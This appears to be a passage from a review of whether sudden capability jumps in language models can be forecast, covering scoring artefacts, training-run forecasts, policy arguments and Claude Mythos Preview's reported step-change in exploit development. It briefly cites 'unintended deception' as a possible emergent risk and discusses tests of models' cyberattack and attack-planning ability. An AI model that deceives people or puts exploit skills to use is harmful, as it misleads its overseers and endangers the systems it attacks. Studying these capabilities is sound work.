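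The Brier score, a continuous score that the 2023 paper had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, was no easier to predict here than the share itself, because it also depends on the wrong options. Wu and Lo found the same trade-off. When they scored the right option without dividing by the total, the curves for arithmetic and Persian became easier to extend but less informative about accuracy, which is what users care about.

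Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so there is a trend to fit. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

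Lourie and colleagues surveyed 46 tasks and found that only 39% followed a simple trend, which suggests that the problem is not confined to a few odd benchmarks. They sorted complete curves by shape and did not try to predict the larger models' results from the smaller ones, so the figure does not measure how often forecasts fail. Still, a forecaster who assumed a straight line after the usual transformation would have been wrong about most of these tasks. Results from small models alone may not show which kind of task it is, because a task that jumps later looks the same below the threshold as one that never improves.

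Loss can mislead when comparing models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, against loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached better scores sooner. The order reversed when they used loss on computer code instead. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues correctly forecast that the second version of OpenLLaMA would jump on MMLU before the first, and concluded that its training data was probably better. But they measured both versions by loss on C4, and a different choice of text might have changed the comparison.

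Forecasting looks more promising when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same data and with equal loss had equal abilities, even when their size, design and tokenizer differed. Lourie and colleagues caution that forecasting may become more reliable with better methods, as neural network training did.

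### Forecasting a single training run

Some abilities appear at different times in training runs that differ only in random seed, so a forecast for a model size may be wrong for the one model a developer trains. Howe tries to forecast each run separately in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a July 2026 preprint.

Induction here means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It depends on a pair of attention heads like the ones that Baherwani and colleagues found. Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds, and watched for a head that attends to the previous token. The forecasting rule was that induction would appear 975 steps, give or take 150, after the head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

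Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. Howe set the forecast's margin using half of the runs, and all 15 of the others fell within it. The forecast window was 300 steps, about a sixth of the full range, so the rule did much better than predicting the average step for every run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

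Howe then tested the rule under new conditions without adjusting it. It was right in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs in a second artificial language, but it failed in two other experiments. In one, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the signal and the jump. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears, and this version was right in all five runs of a further test. In the other, which used a language where looking at the previous token is useful even without induction, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour as well removed the false alarms.

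The design is stricter than in most of this research. Howe fixed the rules before the new runs, included runs where the ability could not appear, and reported the failures. But the work has a single author, and the advance record of the rules is in Howe's own repository, with no outside registration. The models have two layers, and all the training ran on one consumer graphics card. Other people would need to repeat the work before anyone relies on the figures.

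Even if the results hold, the forecast comes about 85% of the way to the jump, in a run that is already under way. It does not predict whether a model ten times the size will have some new ability, which is the broader question the lists raise. The method also requires knowing which internal change precedes the jump. Researchers know this for induction, but nobody has identified such a signal for guessing a film from emoji or answering law questions, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern lack one. A developer training a very large model would also have only one run, with no others for calibrating the delay between the signal and the jump.

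### A wrong diagnosis for Word in Context

The 2022 paper contains a few forecasts, or statements close to forecasts, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The best-documented case is GPT-3's failure on Word in Context, which its developers tentatively blamed on its design (it reads text only from left to right) or its training objective (it learned by predicting the next word instead of repairing damaged text). According to Wei and colleagues, the developers proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions.

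Chinchilla 70B then strengthened the evidence for such a limit. It used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-3 and also scored at chance with a single example. Anyone extending the curve from those models would have forecast that models using even more compute would still score at chance.

PaLM 540B beat chance without the proposed change. The comparison within the PaLM family is more useful because those models share a design. PaLM 62B used slightly less compute than GPT-3 175B, and the large rise came between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, which used nearly nine times as much compute as PaLM 62B. More scale was enough to beat chance, at least with PaLM's training data.

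The jump at 540 billion parameters shows that a model didn't need to read in both directions to pass the test. It doesn't show that the diagnosis was baseless, since a model of GPT-3's size that reads in both directions might have passed too. Nor is the case an example of a successful forecast, because Wei and colleagues describe it after the result and cite no prediction that the jump would come at that size. The case is a good reason to distrust the claim that a flat curve reveals a permanent limit. It is weaker evidence that jumps can't be forecast, because nobody seems to have tried a serious method on it, such as finetuning the smaller models.

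### What happened to the 45 flat tasks

Wei and colleagues also called the tasks that language models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", and listed 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance. The list includes sudoku, finding checkmate in one move, recognising handwritten digits drawn in text characters, and a Python programming challenge. It gives no dates, model sizes or probabilities.

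Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, found that prompting models to write out their reasoning raised scores on several tasks with otherwise flat curves. Three of these tasks are among the 45. "Multistep arithmetic" consists of nested sums, "tracking shuffled objects" asks who holds what after a series of swaps, and "web of lies" asks whether someone is telling the truth, given a chain of claims about who lies.

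These count as hits if the claim is only that language models would one day do the tasks, but they are poor evidence that scale would make the tasks possible. PaLM, one of the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested, had been guessing but could already do better with another prompt. Wei and colleagues cite this work in the same paper. The list of 45 therefore describes what models could do with ordinary few-shot prompting, not everything they could do in 2022.

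The most striking reversal is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. No model in the 2022 comparison beat chance. By 2026, ARC Prize had verified scores near 98% on this benchmark, which it calls ARC-AGI-1. (It is a different test from both ARC-AGI-3 and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.)

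Much besides scale changed in those four years. Newer models reason at length before they answer, developers knew the benchmark well, and ARC Prize's test puzzles and procedure differ from BIG-Bench's. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of most of the models involved. The result disproves any claim that language models could never solve such puzzles. But it cannot be placed on the same curve as the flat scores from 2022, so it doesn't show at what scale the ability appeared or whether there was a jump.

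Four successes out of 45 also can't be treated as a hit rate, since we know about these four because they succeeded. A fair score would need the current result for every task on the list, including obscure ones such as "which wiki edit" and "kanji ascii" that few people still run. Even 45 out of 45 would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a statement that a future model might do a task can't be proved false if it has no deadline.

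The 2022 data would have supported a bolder forecast. GPT-3 and LaMDA were at chance on 87 of the tasks in the paper's emergent and flat groups. The PaLM models beat chance on 42 of these, or 48%, and the largest PaLM was trained with 4.6 times as much compute as the largest LaMDA. If the same share held for another increase of that size, a model trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would beat chance on about 22 of the remaining 45. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because PaLM's gains came partly from different training data and the remaining tasks were harder. But a developer could have tested it by training a model with that much compute on PaLM's data and using the same prompts.

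## How the lists are used in arguments about the predictability of AI progress

In debates about AI policy, some people cite the listed jumps, such as the one in three-digit addition, as evidence that nobody can foresee what the next model will be able to do. Others cite criticism of the lists and conclude that progress is steady and that alarm about the jumps was a mistake.

### Predictable on average, unpredictable in detail

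Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made the first argument a few months before Wei and colleagues published their survey. They worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they saw a "paradoxical combination" in models such as GPT-3:

1. A model's loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale, and models with lower loss tend to do better on many tasks.
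2. Performance on a specific task can rise abruptly, and it is unclear when or why this happens.
3. People can type in anything, so neither the developer nor the users may know about an ability until somebody happens to ask for it.
4. Developers can therefore count on a larger model being better overall, which encourages them to build it, but they can't anticipate the consequences of releasing it.

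A model's average performance can be predictable even when its performance on a single task is not. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

They give three examples of abrupt change.

| Task and models | Smaller models | Largest model |
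|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion (chance is 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The first two rises are large, but they occur across wide gaps in size between the largest GPT-3 and Gopher models and the next largest in each family. The third occurs across only a doubling in size, but it is only 7 points. Under the rule suggested earlier (at most 5 points above chance, then at least 15), the programming curve would not count as a jump. The addition curve fails too, because the 13-billion-parameter model had already reached 8%, which gave forecasters an early sign that the score was leaving zero. The three curves show uneven growth, but they don't show that anyone tried to forecast the larger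 model's score and failed.

The third premise does not depend on jumps. To illustrate it, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task because the potential for harm is obvious. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

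The model was also biased. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when the prompt included it.

Nobody had built the models for this, so the ability was unexpected. But the ratio rose smoothly with model size from about 12 billion parameters. The toxicity of the models' writing, another harm that Ganguli and colleagues measured, also rose smoothly. A developer who had thought to plot either curve could have extrapolated it. Lists of jumps can't show how often this kind of surprise occurs, because compilers only have curves for tasks that somebody has thought to test.

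Forum writers and The Decoder have made much the same argument from reported jumps, and The Decoder particularly emphasized the number of jumps. But one well-checked jump is enough to show that jumps happen, and a long list drawn mostly from two test collections can't show that most abilities appear suddenly.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

None of the abilities in Wei and colleagues' summary table is dangerous in itself. The policy argument therefore also relies on the inference that if abilities such as unscrambling words can appear suddenly, abilities such as breaking into computer networks can too.

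Wei and colleagues argue by analogy that risks could emerge in the same way as few-shot abilities, which nobody had explicitly put into the models' training. They list hidden vulnerabilities, unintended deception and harmful content as possible risks in future models. Among the risks they could already measure, larger models did better on a test of gender bias about occupations but were more likely to memorise their training data. Wei and colleagues add that such risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence.

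Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned the analogy into a case for regulation. The paper has 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorse every claim. One of its three main concerns is the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem":

1. Overall performance improves smoothly, but specific abilities can improve quite suddenly.
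2. A general-purpose model might be able to do so many things that nobody can test for all of them.
3. People can add to a model's abilities after its release, by finetuning it, finding better prompts or connecting it to tools.
4. A dangerous ability could therefore arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so rules that don't require enough testing before release may fail to prevent severe harm.

The lists support only the first premise. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate it with a chart of abrupt curves and cite two tasks from Wei's list, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Even if all those jumps were artefacts of scoring, the second and third premises would still be good reasons to test models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Language models were already in use when users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers. Years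 after GPT-3's release, one user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction.

The conclusion is also only that a dangerous ability *could* arise without warning, and a few credible jumps are enough to support that. The lists are little help in estimating how likely this is, because the test collections behind them are not samples of dangerous abilities.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss several ways to decide which models to regulate, including a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. PaLM 540B, the largest model on Wei's list, used about a fortieth of that, so no entry shows what happens near the threshold. The argument for the threshold relies on a smooth trend, in which models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities. Anderljung and colleagues concede that better algorithms will let developers get the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed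 threshold would gradually miss more of the models that should be regulated.

Another of their proposals, more closely connected to the lists, is that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, for example by limiting how much more compute a new model may use than the largest model "known to be safe". Such a rule would prevent a developer from leaving a gap between models as wide as the one below Chinchilla 70B. A dangerous ability might still appear within a smaller step, but testers could compare the new model with a recent one just below it.

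Later writers accept the first premise but draw different conclusions from it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill is harder to contain than one that improves predictably. The review expresses the hope that researchers will find the loss at which each class of ability tends to appear, so that developers know when to look for it. Du and colleagues' threshold for MMLU is an early example, but each developer would have to calibrate such a threshold for its own models.

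*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares new abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing at a certain temperature, and concludes that the exact scope and nature of these abilities are unpredictable. But the freezing of water is easy to predict, so the comparison supports only the claim that new abilities appear suddenly.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) relies instead on experts' repeated surprise at how soon breakthroughs came. It argues that this unpredictability makes every other AI risk worse, because safety researchers and governments prepare for the wrong timetable. But if forecasts are always too late, forecasters can correct for that bias. CSET describes a case where they seem to have done so. In forecasting contests run by Steinhardt, participants in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022, but the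 forecasts made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate. A string of underestimates also doesn't show whether progress was smooth or sudden, since people can underestimate a smooth trend.

### The argument that progress is predictable

The opposing argument starts from the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. CSET quotes its central claim, that jumps appear because of "the researcher's choice of metric" and not because the models change fundamentally as they grow. People who conclude from this that progress is predictable need three premises:

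1. Jumps appear mainly under scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers.
2. The same answers improve steadily under a rule that does give partial credit.
3. A steady improvement can be extended to larger models and converted back into the score that people care about.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave good evidence for the first two premises on some tasks, especially arithmetic with GPT-3. The third premise is the weakest. Anderljung and colleagues, who replied to the 2023 paper in an appendix, point out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, for example how often a self-driving car crashes. They also argue that forecasters often don't know in advance which partial-credit score to use.

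Their example is a wrong answer in maths. If the question is 12 ÷ 4, a model that multiplies by mistake answers 48, and a model that guesses might answer 5. The guess is closer to 3, but the first model made only one mistake and may be nearer to being able to divide. Scores based on numerical distance and on the number of wrong operations would rank the two models differently and could lead to different forecasts. Schaeffer's own later work supports this caution. It found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests remains hard to forecast because it depends on the wrong options too.

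Google DeepMind makes a more limited claim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out its approach to making very capable AI systems safe. One premise is that general capabilities "tend not to show large, sudden jumps". This matters because abrupt jumps across many tasks would create risks that are harder to mitigate than those from smooth gains. The paper cites Owen (2024), who forecast average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU for models with ten times as much compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. It adds that developers have only rarely increased compute tenfold over existing models.

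An error of 20 points is quite large, and a forecast within this margin could still miss a rise that the simple rule counts as a jump. Ganguli and colleagues cite MMLU as an example of abrupt change, while Google DeepMind cites it as a broad benchmark on which people can roughly predict scores. The two uses are compatible, because the abrupt rise in Gopher's score came across a 43-fold increase in compute, well beyond a factor of ten.

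The Google DeepMind paper also accepts that performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable even when the overall benchmark is roughly predictable. It therefore agrees with Ganguli and colleagues on both parts of their paradox but differs in emphasis. Which emphasis is right depends on how a model could become dangerous. Smooth averages are reassuring if a model becomes dangerous only by improving on most tasks, but less so if a single skill is enough.

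### The House committee's letter

The 2023 paper soon reached the US Congress. On 14 December 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its new AI Safety Institute. The office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, one of the signatories, announced the letter in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

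According to CSET, the committee wrote that research on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET understands the committee to mean that Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis debunked Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed less than the letter claimed. They found that some reported jumps disappear when researchers score the same answers differently. They could query GPT-3 but not the models behind most of Wei's list, and they wrote that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

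Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", so the two papers disagree less about scoring than the word "debunked" implies. They disagree mainly about how many jumps scoring explains. Du and colleagues' work on MMLU, published after the letter, suggests that it doesn't explain all of them.

The criticism is also a poor reason to doubt the value of the institute's research. If scoring rules can make steady progress look sudden, governments need people who can measure AI systems well, and NIST is a measurement agency.

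### Self-taught machines and late metrics

Press accounts exaggerated in the other direction. CSET quotes a voiceover from the American television programme *60 Minutes*, according to which certain AI systems were "teaching themselves" things nobody had expected them to be able to do. The claim that the skills were unexpected is defensible, since developers find out what a trained model can do only by testing it.

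The claim that models are "teaching themselves" is wrong, and CSET points out that no scientific definition of emergence ever included it. Developers choose the training text and run the program that trains the model on it. GPT-3 did not set out to learn addition. The phrase recasts researchers' failure to foresee an ability as a claim about what machines want, and scaling curves can't support such a claim.

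CSET thinks that continuous metrics have made some jumps more predictable, but that serious gaps remain. Its most important objection to the optimists is that researchers devised the alternative metrics for arithmetic and similar tasks only after they had seen the jumps.

Later work has only partly answered this. Snell and colleagues could check their forecasts only on tasks whose results were already available. But AISI built its simulated network attack with 32 steps, so it had a partial-credit score before any model completed the attack. Testers can prepare such a score in advance when they know what success requires and can divide the task into steps.

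CSET gives planning a biological attack as an example of a task that is hard to divide. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had groups of people spend hundreds of hours on such plans, some with a language model and some without, and then scored the results. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a quick, continuous measure to predict the scale at which a future model would help. The experiment also came almost a year after GPT-4's release, so even a test of an existing model can be too slow to inform the decision to release it. No metric can help predict an ability that nobody thought to measure.

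### What the experts agree on in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official scientific position. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and several international organisations. It repeats the view of Ganguli and colleagues that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such leaps easier to forecast, and that "they disagree on how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are".

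The report's example doesn't fit the argument well. According to the report, general-purpose models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. A new prompt caused this jump, so someone can get it from an existing model without training a larger one. It is a good example of an ability that testers can miss, and it supports the advice to keep testing models after release. But it is weak evidence on whether developers can use a scaling curve to anticipate what their next model will do.

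The report's own summary also leaves out the disagreement among researchers about how unpredictable new capabilities are. It says only that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably", so a policymaker who reads only the summary would not learn of the dispute.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a leap or a trend?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revived the argument in April 2026. Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, quotes Anthropic's technical report on the model as describing a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners under the name Project Glasswing. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was "a step-change over previous frontier models".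 They were most worried by its ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine these into a complete one.

Rathod (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills and that they were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This closely matches the account in Ganguli and colleagues, in which broad progress produces a large change in one particular ability. It also means that anyone following the general trend had reason to expect the model to be better at hacking, though not necessarily this much better.

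None of these statements includes a claim that the gain surprised Anthropic. They describe its size ("step-change") and its origin ("not explicitly trained"). Showing that it was unpredictable would require an incorrect forecast made before the model existed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in describing its new model as a leap, so outside tests are valuable.

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and described it as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. It reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges (self-contained hacking puzzles) and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. In the first test on the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs and Opus 4.6 completed none. This is weak evidence of a leap, because two equally good models would produce that split in Mythos Preview's favour about 10% of the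 time. The newer checkpoint's six completions are stronger evidence, because equally good models would produce a split of six to none only about 0.5% of the time.

Marcus makes the main case that Mythos was on trend in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He wrote it in May 2026, after the research group METR published a graph of the longest software tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Mythos reached about 16 hours. Marcus objected that the graph covers only software development and uses a success rate of only 50%. He also thought that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. Citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, he wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure.

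Marcus and Anthropic were mostly discussing different things, since Marcus was not writing about cyberattacks. A model can be close to the trend on an average of many tests and still be far ahead of its predecessor on one of them.

Even the general trend is open to dispute. Rathod reports that on another capability index, AECI, the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analyst places the break between the two periods. The slope could rise this much even if Mythos Preview was near the old trend line. Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month, and a new model scores four points higher than the last one, released two months earlier. The new model is only two points above the old line, but the slope between the two models is double the old slope. The range is wide partly because most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview to measure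 it precisely.

Mythos Preview would be a poor entry on a list of jumps, because Anthropic has not disclosed its size, so it can't be placed on a scaling curve, and because Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps of AISI's attack on average. Still, the reported leap affected how Anthropic released the model. Cheng and colleagues say that its ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic did not need a forecast to find this ability, because it tested the finished model before offering it to the public, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended. But according to Huang, Anthropic also deployed the model internally. To have safeguards ready for internal use, a company needs to test the model before its own staff start using it, or predict the ability while the model is still in training.
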